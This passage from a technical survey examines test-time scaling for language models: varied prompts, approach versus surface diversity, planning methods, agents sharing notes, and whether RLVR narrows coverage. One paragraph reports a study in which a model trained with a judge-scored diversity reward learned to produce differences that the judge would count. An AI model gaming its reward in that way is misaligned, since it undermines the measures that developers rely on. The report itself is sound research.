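Here C_N grows at least in proportion to μ²N/(1 + ε). μ measures how much the prompts differ, as a lower limit on the average deviation between prompts in the logarithm of the failure probability on a solvable problem. ε limits how much worse the altered prompts can be. Using any one of them for all N samples must leave unsolved at most 1 + ε times the share of problems that the original prompt leaves unsolved, with ε below 1. This condition is called fidelity.

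The proof uses the same comparison of means as the two-wording example, but the inequality as stated is too strong. Suppose a test has two problems. The original prompt solves the first problem half the time and never solves the second, and one altered prompt does the reverse. Both assumptions hold, with ε equal to zero. A program that picks one of the two prompts at random for each sample has a 0.75 probability of failing on either problem each time, so after ten samples an average of 5.6% of problems remain unsolved. Under the formula, that share should be below 0.05%.

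The error is in subtracting U_∞, when the proof's earlier steps justify subtracting at most V_∞. The main conclusion still holds in this example, since the original prompt alone would leave half the problems unsolved. But the theorem as printed can't be used to calculate how much faster varied prompts reach a given coverage.

The fidelity condition matters more in practice. In the two-wording example, if the original has a success rate of 0.5, two samples both fail 81% of the time with the altered wording and 25% of the time with the original. The ratio of these failure rates is 3.2, but the theorem allows at most 2. Such reversals can partly cancel out across a benchmark, because the altered wording will be better on other problems.

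Zhou and colleagues' results give a rough check of the theorem's condition. With a majority vote over 40 answers, one plain paraphrase did worse than the original prompt in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. Its error rate was 4% to 19% higher in relative terms, which would be well within the limit. But these are voting errors, and the condition must hold for coverage at the number of samples in use. Wang and colleagues themselves recommend testing whether a change harms single answers before adding it to the mix.

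### More varied answers still have to be chosen

In the same study, altered prompts gave no consistent benefit on MATH when a majority vote chose the answer. A wording that occasionally produces the right answer doesn't help unless that answer gets the most votes across all the prompts combined. In an earlier comparison using eight differently structured prompts, Yu and colleagues also found little average change in voting accuracy.

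The best prompt for a single answer may not be the best for a vote among many answers. Suppose prompt A gives the right answer 45% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time. Prompt B gives the right answer only 35% of the time, but no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. A is better for a single answer, but with 100 votes, A is right about 70% of the time and B over 99%. *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves a general condition for such reversals, based on the right answer's lead over the most common wrong answer under each prompt and on the random variation in that lead.

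Wang and colleagues report that their gains persist when a model judges the answers, but their criteria for success were lenient. On MATH, GPT-4o-mini scored the candidates, and a problem counted as solved if any of the top ten was correct. On HumanEval, the model wrote ten tests, and a program had to pass only one of them. Neither criterion measures how often a user who needs one answer would get a correct one.

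### Altered inputs without random decoding

If the prompts differ enough, the program can use greedy decoding and still obtain different candidates. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, tested this with SmolVLM2-2.2B, a small model that answers questions about images. They made eight versions of each input by altering the image and the text in ways meant to preserve the meaning, and compared the greedy answers with eight temperature samples from the unaltered input. Average scores over nine benchmarks were:

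| How the final answer was chosen | Temperature sampling | Altered inputs, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 36.4 | 40.9 |
| The model selects one answer | 42.8 | 44.6 |

A single greedy answer to the original input averaged 43.8, so voting over altered inputs did worse than not sampling. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the voting score fell from 68.5 to 3.6. Altered inputs beat the single answer only when the model itself selected one of the eight.

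Much of the advantage came from two benchmarks, OCRVQA and GQA, on which the single answer scored 0.0. This suggests that the model was not producing answers in the expected form, which a change to the prompt might fix. On the other seven benchmarks, altering the inputs and having the model select an answer averaged 56.2, compared with 55.1 for temperature sampling and 56.3 for the single answer. The evidence therefore supports altering the inputs over this use of temperature, but there is little support for choosing it over answering once.

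Kaya and colleagues got better results by using the altered inputs together to generate one answer. At each step, the software averaged the next-token probabilities from all eight versions and added the most likely token to the shared answer. This scored 47.9 across all nine benchmarks. On the seven with a nonzero baseline, it averaged 59.0, 2.7 points above the single-answer baseline. The variation makes the shared answer more robust, and because the method produces only one answer, it doesn't need a way to choose among candidates.

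### Changing the worked examples between rounds

The worked examples in a prompt can also improve as the model solves more questions. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) describes a method for a batch of questions. The first round uses an ordinary prompt and removes the questions that the model solves. In each later round, the program adds to the prompt for each unsolved question the three most similar solved questions, with the model's own answers.

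In a preliminary test on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, prompts built from similar questions gave higher coverage than a fixed prompt:

| Samples per question | Fixed prompt | Examples from similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 75.8% |
| 4 | 79.8% | 81.3% |
| 8 | 85.9% | 87.9% |

The difference at eight samples is four questions. With four options per question, eight random guesses would include the right answer 90% of the time, so more varied guessing could explain the gain. The method still did better than the alternatives in a separate test with GPT-5 Nano, which is more informative because it took a majority vote and didn't use the answer key to decide when to stop.

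It also had the highest coverage in every main experiment except the one with GPT-5 Nano on Reasoning Gym, a set of generated puzzles. The main experiments covered four models and five benchmarks in mathematics, programming and reasoning. But they used the correct answers to decide which questions were solved, so the examples were better than a user without an answer key could normally find. The advantage remained in smaller tests where another model judged the answers or where 5% of the correctness labels were wrong.

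Changing the examples in the prompt sometimes did worse than ordinary sampling when the examples were chosen at random, especially with reasoning models. But on MATH-500, random examples that changed between rounds beat a fixed set. This suggests that variation itself helps somewhat, though relevant examples help more.

### Less room for improvement on newer models

Stronger models often gain less from a changed prompt. When Wang and colleagues tailored prompts to each HumanEval problem, coverage with 100 samples rose by 4.0% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. For the 72-billion-parameter version, it didn't change in two of the three arrangements and rose by 2.0% in the third. Claude Sonnet 4, the newest model they tested, did gain up to 7.4% on harder programming problems, so even a strong model can benefit when the test is difficult enough.

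The clearest null result comes from *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), which tested three models on 50 competition problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and assigned different reasoning strategies to different voters. In more than 23 experiments, no change to the prompts helped. Nitarach's explanation is that a high temperature had already made the voters' errors less alike, and the weaker strategies lowered accuracy by more than they reduced the remaining overlap in errors.

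The best vote solved 42 problems, and 20 samples covered about 45.5 on average. Nitarach concludes that a better verifier could close this gap but prompt changes can't. With only 50 problems, a small benefit from changing the prompt could have gone unnoticed. The conclusion is also about voting, so varied prompts might still add coverage where a proof checker or good tests can find a rare correct answer.

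Adding worked examples to a prompt was once a standard way to improve it, but can now make it worse. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that strong models usually did as well or better without examples, and that the examples mainly taught the expected answer format. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in altered versions of everyday situations, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 100% without examples and 88% to 98% with them, depending on the rules. A set of varied prompts that includes such examples would start with a lower average success rate than the original prompt.

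Personas carry a similar risk. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested personas that describe the person asking a factual question, not the model. Descriptions unrelated to the topic usually lowered accuracy, by up to 55% of its original level on a set of biomedical questions. On those same questions, relevant descriptions raised accuracy for several models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

Changing the prompt can also help without adding any variety. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gave the model the same prompt twice in one input. With reasoning switched off, this improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops had no effect. Wang and colleagues found no benefit from repeating the question when they measured coverage with 40 samples. Both results can be true,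 because a prompt can make each answer more likely to be correct without helping the model solve problems it would otherwise miss in 40 attempts.

For models that reason at length, the same number of samples may use different numbers of tokens depending on the prompt. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found that asking for multiple approaches to programming tasks increased the amount of reasoning 3.0-fold with a concise wording and 6.7-fold with a verbose one. Neutral text of the same length had almost no effect. If reasoning accounts for most of the tokens, ten samples with the concise request use about as many as 30 ordinary ones. A fair test would therefore give both methods the same number of tokens.

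Reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model less sensitive to wording either. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied vision-language models that judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction. Rewording the instruction could change the verdict on the same recording from failure to success. In both models compared, this happened more often with reasoning switched on. Averaging each model's scores over several paraphrases reduced the reversals and the scoring errors for all five models tested. Paraphrasing can therefore also help at the selection stage by making a verifier's scores more reliable without new candidates.

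## Do different approaches matter more than different wording?

A model can reword a solution completely and still use the same method. Surface diversity means differences in wording, notation or layout, and approach diversity means differences in method.

Suppose triangle ABC has sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, and the line that halves the angle at C meets AB at D. How long is CD? *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (June 2026), reproduces six correct solutions from one small model. All six first show that D divides AB into lengths of 5 and 4. These are three of the ways they finish:

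| Last step | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Formula for the length of a bisector | CD = √(15 × 12 × (1 − 9²/27²)) = √160 |
| The same formula, squared | CD² = 15 × 12 × (1 − 9²/27²) = 160 |
| Law of cosines in triangle ACD | CD² = 15² + 5² − 2 × 15 × 5 × 3/5 = 160 |

The first two differ only superficially, while the third takes a different approach. Four of the six solutions used the bisector formula. None used the shortest route, which is to apply Pythagoras's theorem to the right angle at B, giving CD² = 12² + 4² = 160. Two solutions put the right angle at the wrong corner, but this didn't affect their answers because they never used the right angle.

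Lee and colleagues count two correct solutions as different approaches if they clearly differ in their mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem, or in viewpoint, such as using coordinates instead of pure geometry.

### Why the usual measures confuse the two

The simplest measures of diversity compare words. One common version lists every pair of neighbouring words in each text and computes:

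distance = 1 − (word pairs in both texts) / (word pairs in either text)

"AD is 5 and DB is 4" and "DB is 4 and AD is 5" state the same facts, but they share four of their eight distinct word pairs, so the distance between them is 0.5.

Embedding distance uses a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A third measure extracts the equations from a set of solutions and calculates the share that are unique. A program that compares equations as text counts 5x + 4x = 9 and 5k + 4k = 9 as two different equations.

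To compare such measures with human judgement, Lee and colleagues collected 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems from MATH. Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees judged whether the solutions in each pair used the same approach, with two people assigned to each pair. The two agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so whether two solutions use the same approach is partly a matter of opinion.

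Word and embedding distances often disagreed with the human labels. One reason is that correct solutions to the same problem restate the same conditions and use the same notation, so they share a lot of text whatever their method. The typical word overlap was 61%, which can hide the smaller part where the methods differ.

The other reason is paraphrase. The researchers reworded solutions without changing the approach, such as by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. Small changes like this were enough to make solutions with the same approach look further apart than solutions with different approaches. Changing the overall presentation as well made little further difference.

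More elaborate measures had similar problems. They usually distinguished a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. One measure uses a language model to break each solution into steps, then compares the steps. On single pairs of solutions, it did no better than counting word pairs.

Lee and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 sort solutions by approach, with instructions to merge groups when in doubt. It matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It made only two errors on the 64 pairs where both annotators had agreed, which leaves ten errors on the 16 disputed pairs. It is therefore reliable on clear cases but not on borderline ones. Claude Sonnet 5 also matched 85% of the labels, but it made seven errors on the clear cases.

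### Sixteen solutions, one approach or four

Testing approach diversity requires problems that can be solved in several ways. GPT-5.2 proposed four approaches to each problem, and a small model, Qwen3-4B, tried each one eight times. The researchers kept the problems for which at least three distinct approaches each led to the right answer at least once. About a third of the MATH training problems qualified, compared with 0.7% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K and 49% of the olympiad-level problems in OlympiadBench.

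Three other models then wrote solutions that followed these approaches. For each of 469 problems, Lee and colleagues put together sets of 16 solutions that covered one, two or four approaches. They picked the approaches at random, so a single solution was equally likely to be correct in every kind of set. The table shows the change from one approach to four:

| Model | Majority voting | Best-of-n | Coverage |
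|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% → 64.9% | 67.0% → 72.7% | 81.7% → 86.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% → 57.4% | 46.5% → 54.9% | 69.3% → 77.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% → 71.6% | 72.6% → 78.8% | 83.9% → 89.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with approaches it proposed itself | 67.4% → 69.8% | 74.6% → 75.8% | 84.6% → 86.7% |

Using two approaches gave intermediate results in every case. As with mixed wordings, coverage rises because the set of answers no longer depends on a single choice. If only one approach in four works, and it succeeds 40% of the time, 16 attempts with one randomly chosen approach have about a 25% chance of including a correct answer. Four attempts with each approach have an 87% chance.

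Voting improved even more than coverage did, probably because solutions that use the same approach tend to contain the same mistake, so their wrong answers match and collect votes. Yu and colleagues had found little such gain from restructuring prompts, so this is some evidence that changing the method improves voting more than changing the presentation does.

The experiment shows that spreading 16 solutions over different approaches is better than making them all follow one randomly chosen approach. It doesn't measure how much a user would gain over ordinary sampling, in which the model picks its own approach each time and already mixes several.

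The approaches in the first three rows also came from a stronger model, and the researchers had used the answer key to remove the ones that never worked. When GPT-4o-mini proposed its own approaches, the gains were less than half as large, and the gain for best-of-n was not statistically significant.

### Approaches that the model can't carry out

A model may be too weak to follow a good alternative approach to a problem. Lee and colleagues tested this by training two copies of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions in one response. One copy learned from examples with three different approaches, and the other from examples with one approach in three formats. On OlympiadBench, an average of 67.6% of the first copy's solutions were correct, compared with 55.5% of the second's. The first copy got at least one of the three solutions right on 69.8% of the problems, and the second did so on 65.8%. On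 AIME, the first copy again had the higher average, but it got at least one solution right on slightly fewer problems (56.7% against 58.3%).

The advantage seemed to depend on whether Qwen3-4B could carry out the alternatives. On problems where it could, learning from different approaches raised accuracy by 11.7 points. On 30 other problems, where several approaches worked for a stronger model but not for Qwen3-4B, the gain was 3.5 points, with a margin of error that included zero. This result fits the explanation, but 30 problems are too few to establish it.

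### Training that kept the wrong kind of diversity

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. This training can make a model's answers more alike, so some versions also reward variety. Lee and colleagues checked whether these versions preserve different approaches or only surface differences.

They counted the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions. If 60 of a model's 64 correct solutions use one approach and four use another, a random 16 will include the second approach 69% of the time, so the expected number is 1.69. Averages over 150 problems were:

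| Training | Reward for variety | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Standard RLVR | None | 1.71 | 1.76 |
| DQO | Embedding distance | 1.69 | 1.51 |
| DIVER | Different wording | 1.61 | 1.52 |
| DIVER | Different equations | 1.75 | 1.57 |

The figures for the trained 3B models are averages over three training runs. None of the three variety rewards clearly preserved more approaches than standard training, and all of them preserved fewer on the larger model. The rewards did maintain the surface measures they targeted. In the DIVER run that rewarded different wording, wording became more varied between training steps 25 and 100, but 81% of that increase came from greater differences in wording among solutions that used the same approach.

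After standard training, the 3B model used fewer approaches, but its coverage of OlympiadBench with 32 samples rose from 60.3% to 64.4% because its single attempts had become much more accurate.

The researchers also tried directly rewarding the model they were training for using different approaches. An open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, sorted the correct solutions to each problem by approach. In one version, every solution in a group of n received a bonus of 1/√n. Eight correct solutions with one approach would receive about 2.8 in total, while two groups of four would receive 4, so the bonus favored spreading solutions across approaches.

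The reward didn't help. By GPT-5.2's count, this version ended with 1.43 approaches, fewer than standard training. That was a 38% drop from before training, but the drop was only 18% by the count of the judge that supplied the reward. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to produce differences that this judge would count. Even by that judge's count, the three versions they tried ended with 1.66 to 1.79 approaches, about the same as the 1.70 for standard training. The experiment used only the 3B model, and a better judge might give a better result.

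### Choosing a plan before writing the solution

If success depends mainly on the approach, a program can first collect approaches and then have the model carry them out. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, tested this premise on programming problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote five ideas for each of 75 problems that it sometimes solved, and then 25 programs for each idea. The success rate for each idea tended to be close to 0% or 100%, so writing more programs from a bad idea rarely helps.

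Their method, PlanSearch, works as follows:

1. The model writes three to six observations about the problem, such as a useful property of the input.
2. The program forms every combination of at most two observations. Four observations give 11 combinations, including the empty one.
3. For each combination, the model derives new observations, and the program combines those in the same way.
4. For each of the resulting combinations, the model describes a solution in words. It then assumes that this solution is wrong, criticises it and writes another.
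5. The model turns every description into pseudocode and then into a working program.

This usually produces 300 to 400 programs per problem. Some observations are false, but they can still lead the model to ideas it would otherwise miss. Wang, Cassano and colleagues also tried a simpler method, IdeaSearch, in which the model describes one solution and then writes the program in a separate step. The table shows coverage on LiveCodeBench:

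| Model | One program | 200 ordinary programs | 200 with IdeaSearch | 200 with PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describing an idea first accounted alone for about two thirds of the gain. PlanSearch hardly helped o1-mini, an early reasoning model that already covered 91% of the problems. PlanSearch also lowered the success rate of a single attempt for several models, because it makes them try less promising ideas.

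These results compare equal numbers of programs, but PlanSearch uses more computation per program. Wang, Cassano and colleagues report that it also did better with equal amounts of computation, though only when those amounts were large enough.

### Using one theorem at a time

*GuidedSampling* (Handa, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter procedure. The model names a concept that might solve the problem, usually a theorem. It then gets the problem again with its earlier suggestions and names another concept, repeating this until it reaches a set number or has no more to suggest. The program divides its 100 samples equally among the concepts, and the model writes each solution with one concept in the prompt.

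Handa and colleagues give the example of finding the largest possible value of (x − y)/(x⁴ + y⁴ + 6). In ordinary sampling, 892 of 1,000 solutions used the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and they attribute the repeated wrong answers to this reliance on one approach. With GuidedSampling, only 77 of 1,000 did.

But that inequality does solve the problem. Applying it to x⁴, 1, 1 and 1 gives x⁴ + 3 ≥ 4x, and similarly y⁴ + 3 ≥ −4y. Adding the two shows that the fraction is at most 1/4, with equality at x = 1 and y = −1. The model had chosen a workable theorem but used it badly. A theorem's name therefore describes an approach only roughly, because attempts that use the same theorem can still differ in ways that matter.

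Handa and colleagues report that, on average across three models, coverage with 50 samples improved by 21.8% on MATH, 11.9% on GPQA-Diamond, 11.3% on HumanEval and 3.1% on OlympiadBench. These four figures average 12%, but the paper's abstract gives 21.6%. The results are also somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best number of concepts for each case after seeing the scores.

It isn't clear that more approaches caused the improvement. On MATH, where the gain was largest, the average number of different concepts among the solutions rose only from 3.54 to 3.66. The samples may have spread more evenly over those concepts, as in the inequality example, or naming a theorem may have helped each attempt.

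Handa and colleagues derive a condition for concepts to make a single attempt more accurate. If a relevant concept multiplies the success rate by at least some factor, the share of relevant concepts must exceed one divided by that factor. For example, if a relevant concept triples the success rate, more than a third of the concepts must be relevant, ignoring occasional successes with irrelevant ones. Coverage can improve even when this condition fails, as with PlanSearch, which raised coverage but made single attempts less accurate.

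Some models can't generate enough concepts. Qwen2.5-3B averaged only 1.13 per HumanEval problem, and the method lowered its coverage. When it used concepts from Llama-3.2-3B, which averaged 7.58, its coverage rose above that of ordinary sampling. The method also did 3.3% worse than ordinary sampling on a test of everyday knowledge, where there are no theorems to name.

Majority voting over the guided solutions averaged 35.9%, compared with 32.8% for ordinary ones. All these comparisons hold the number of samples equal but not the number of tokens, and suggesting the concepts takes some extra computation.

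### Planning several attempts together

In *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), one model, the planner, reads the problem and writes four solution outlines in a single list. A second model, the executor, then writes a full solution for each outline without seeing the others. Repeating this 16 times produces 64 solutions.

The executor is a reasoning model, but the planner is the corresponding base model, which hasn't had the later training that produces long reasoning. Reasoning models made poor planners because they tended to settle on one strategy and start solving the problem.

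A planner could improve on independent sampling without making any single attempt better. Suppose each of five attempts has a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, at least one succeeds 41% of the time. If the planner could assign them so that no two ever succeed on the same occasion, this would rise to 50%. With ten attempts, it would rise from 65% to 100%. Real attempts overlap, so 50% and 100% are upper limits.

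Wu and colleagues also trained the planner, rewarding it when at least one of the four solutions was correct. The executor stayed unchanged. On 90 problems from three years of AIME, the results with 64 solutions were:

| Executor | Ordinary sampling | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.3% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.6% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

Each planner was the same size as its executor. The trained planner solved eight more problems than ordinary sampling with the smaller executor and four more with the larger one. Across the study's five mathematics benchmarks, it raised coverage by an average of 6.4 points for the smaller executor and 3.6 points for the larger.

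Each solution was limited to 10,000 tokens, not including the outlines. Counting the outlines' tokens is unlikely to change the conclusion for the trained planner, which had higher coverage with 32 solutions than ordinary sampling had with 64. The outlines would have to use about as many tokens as the solutions to cancel that advantage. The untrained planner's gains are smaller, and counting the outlines could reduce them further.

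A low token limit may also favour planning, because a useful outline might help a small model finish before reaching the limit. The advantage of planning could be smaller with a higher limit.

In one example from Wu and colleagues, a problem about a right triangle with two points inside it, planning clearly changed the attempts. Four ordinary attempts all set up coordinates and got stuck, and all 64 ordinary solutions used only two approaches. One of the four outlines suggested rotating a point by 120 degrees. The executor tried 60 degrees instead and reached the correct answer, so an outline can suggest a useful approach even when its details are wrong.

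Executors don't always follow the outlines. A model judge scored both executors at about 70% for how closely they followed them, and they sometimes switched strategy when the first one failed. This also affected the planner's reward during training. With 10,000 tokens per solution, the executor could recover from a poor outline, so the planner was still rewarded for it. Cutting the limit to 4,000 tokens improved final coverage by 7.8 points.

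### Should attempts stay independent?

The solutions in a planned set differ from the start, but a discovery made while working on one can't help with the others. This matters little for a problem that takes a few minutes. However, an AI agent that works for hours, running programs and trying things out, may find something that would save the other agents a lot of time.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared independent agents with agents that could write to a shared log. The agents used the same model and had no assigned roles or leader. Each agent using the log had to declare an approach different from those already taken, and to report what worked and what didn't. An agent was supposed to adopt another's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then to keep some variation of its own.

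Their main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Each of the 25 games has six to ten levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played every game 64 times alone and 20 times in teams of each size. The table shows the average share of trials in which at least one agent finished a game:

| Agents | Independent | Sharing notes | Independent agents needed to match the team |
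|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

This is the basis for the paper's summary that a team of k agents matches about 4k independent ones. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve these games easily, but Park and colleagues deliberately chose a model that still failed often.

The multiples in the last column are very uncertain, because teams of five finished only four of the 25 games. The published rates imply that a lone agent finished one of those four games in six of 64 runs, two others in one run each, and the fourth in none. If one of those two single successes had been a failure, it would have taken all 64 runs to match the team of five. If the lone agent had succeeded once more on each of those two games, 21 agents would have been enough.

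The results for individual games are stronger evidence. On the game that no lone agent finished in 64 runs, 13 of 20 teams of five succeeded. On another, three independent agents would have succeeded 26% of the time, while teams of three succeeded 90% of the time.

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model of a task that has several stages. Suppose one agent needs one hour for the first stage and six for the second, while another needs five hours for the first and one for the second. Working alone, the faster agent takes six hours. If they share results, the task takes two hours, because the first agent can do stage one and the second can do stage two. A team can use the fastest agent at every stage. If the task has only one stage, sharing gives no advantage because there are no intermediate results to pass on.

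The agents also have to know when a stage is complete. The games show when a player has finished a level, so the whole team can tell which discoveries worked. A task that gives no feedback until the end is more like a task with one stage, even if it takes many steps.

Teams that shared notes used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. The independent agents did better at budgets below about 400,000 tokens per agent, but at full budgets they needed 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens to match a team.

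Park and colleagues also varied how actions were divided among agents in two of the games. When every agent had a full allowance of actions, a team of five finished more often than five independent agents or one agent with five times the allowance. When five agents had to split one agent's allowance, the team did worse than a single agent because no member had enough actions to explore.

Twenty teams of three agents and 60 lone agents had the same total time to pack irregular shapes into a rectangle. The best team scored 0.945 and the best lone agent 0.883. On the best team, one agent proposed placing pieces where they touched the most occupied squares, but its program was too slow. A second agent used the description to write a version that was fast enough, and the third improved it by also counting contact with the walls.

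On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, two independent agents covered 62.4% of the tasks and two communicating agents solved 60.7%, a difference of less than two tasks. The scoring also favoured the independent agents, because a task counted as solved if either of their results was correct, whereas the team had to submit one shared result. Still, communication didn't help here. The available checks often covered only part of what a task required, so the agents couldn't reliably tell which partial results were worth adopting.

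Communication can also reduce the diversity of a group. If ten agents each have a 10% chance of success, but copy one another until they are effectively following only three separate approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 65% to 27%.

Shared notes don't always prevent duplicated effort either. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents used shared notes while improving a piece of software. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features, and the second version of each feature added nothing to the best score. The paper attributes the first overlap to timing, since neither agent's work was visible when the other began. The second happened even though one agent had announced its plan, because the other hadn't reread the right note. The paper therefore proposes a system in which an adviser explicitly assigns work.

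*Athanor* (2026) reports a longer run in which four agents trained language models and could use one another's results. Automatic tests scored every version, so the agents could see which ones were worth building on. From hour 21, every new best version either combined the work of several agents or was built from such a combination. By the end, 28 of the last 32 versions they tested drew on training by all four. The agents had pooled their best work, but they had few separate approaches left to try if the shared one had reached a dead end.

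## Does training a model to reason narrow the range of answers it finds?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a standard way to train reasoning models, usually makes a single attempt more accurate. Researchers disagree about whether it also helps when a model gets hundreds of attempts.

Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.5 per sample and another with probability 0.01, and training changes these rates to 0.9 and 0. With 500 samples, the untrained model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%, chance of solving the second. The trained model can solve only the first, however many samples it draws.

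| Samples per problem | Coverage before training | Coverage after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| 500 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The untrained model has higher coverage from the fifth sample on. If training had lowered the second success rate to 0.001 instead of zero, the trained model's coverage would be 70% at 500 samples and would keep rising.

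### How training on one problem can hurt another

In a typical training run, the model writes eight answers to each problem. Training then makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. GRPO, a common form of RLVR, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all eight answers fail. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct (p = 0.01), all eight fail 92% of the time. At p = 0.5, the eight answers almost always include both successes and failures, so the model learns mostly from the easier problem.

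Each update changes weights that the model uses for every problem. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that in an idealised version of this training, no success rate would fall if each problem had its own weights. Success rates fall because an update that helps with one problem can make the solution to another less likely. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which also uses a two-problem example, calls the result polarisation, because some success rates move towards one and others towards zero.

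### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such reversals in mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they mainly tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models (the same models before RLVR) overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 samples.

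The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models didn't. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model hadn't solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already give, but doesn't teach it new ways to reason.

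The trained model's less random output explains only part of its loss in coverage. When the researchers raised its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through a longer GRPO run and tested it on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Training steps | Correct with one sample | Coverage with 256 samples |
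|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy and lowered coverage by less than a point. The next 300 raised single-attempt accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered coverage by 4.4 points. But three of six versions trained with different algorithms matched or slightly exceeded the base model's coverage at 256 samples on this test, and all six slightly exceeded it on MATH-500.

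### Were the base models guessing?

Wen and colleagues replied that coverage gives base models credit for right answers reached by faulty reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. The base model caught up as usual on ordinary coverage. But when they counted only solutions whose reasoning a judge model marked as correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every sample size up to 1,024.

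They also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, it earns a higher average reward, and training makes it more common. This argument covers the training problems and doesn't guarantee improvement on others. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, an easier competition, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

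Guessing is a serious concern on AIME, where 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues used a small model to judge the reasoning, but when Taşaltı and colleagues later tested that model, it approved most solutions whose final answer had been changed to a wrong one. Its verdicts are therefore weak evidence about the reasoning.

Yue and colleagues had checked the reasoning in some of the rare successes by hand. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. On AIME 2024, they could judge six such problems, and five had at least one sound solution. The same reversal appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Lucky answers therefore probably exaggerate the base models' lead on AIME but don't explain the reversal everywhere.

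### Does longer or broader training help?

Another reply is that the early experiments were too short and too narrow. Wen and colleagues describe two projects that trained differently. ProRL suggested that earlier runs had often used a single subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had explored much. It trained for longer and reported new patterns of reasoning, though it also found losses in coverage. AceReason-Nemotron reported higher coverage at up to 1,024 samples, with a lasting advantage on recent programming problems.

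The gains may depend on the task. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL extended what a model could solve on puzzles made of letters in a grid, where the base model had done poorly. The paper also ran its own experiments on artificial families of programming problems designed to require unfamiliar strategies. With training in stages, a model reached a 100% success rate on one family. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve an unfamiliar kind of problem, but a result on one artificial family is weak evidence about coverage on a broad mathematics test.

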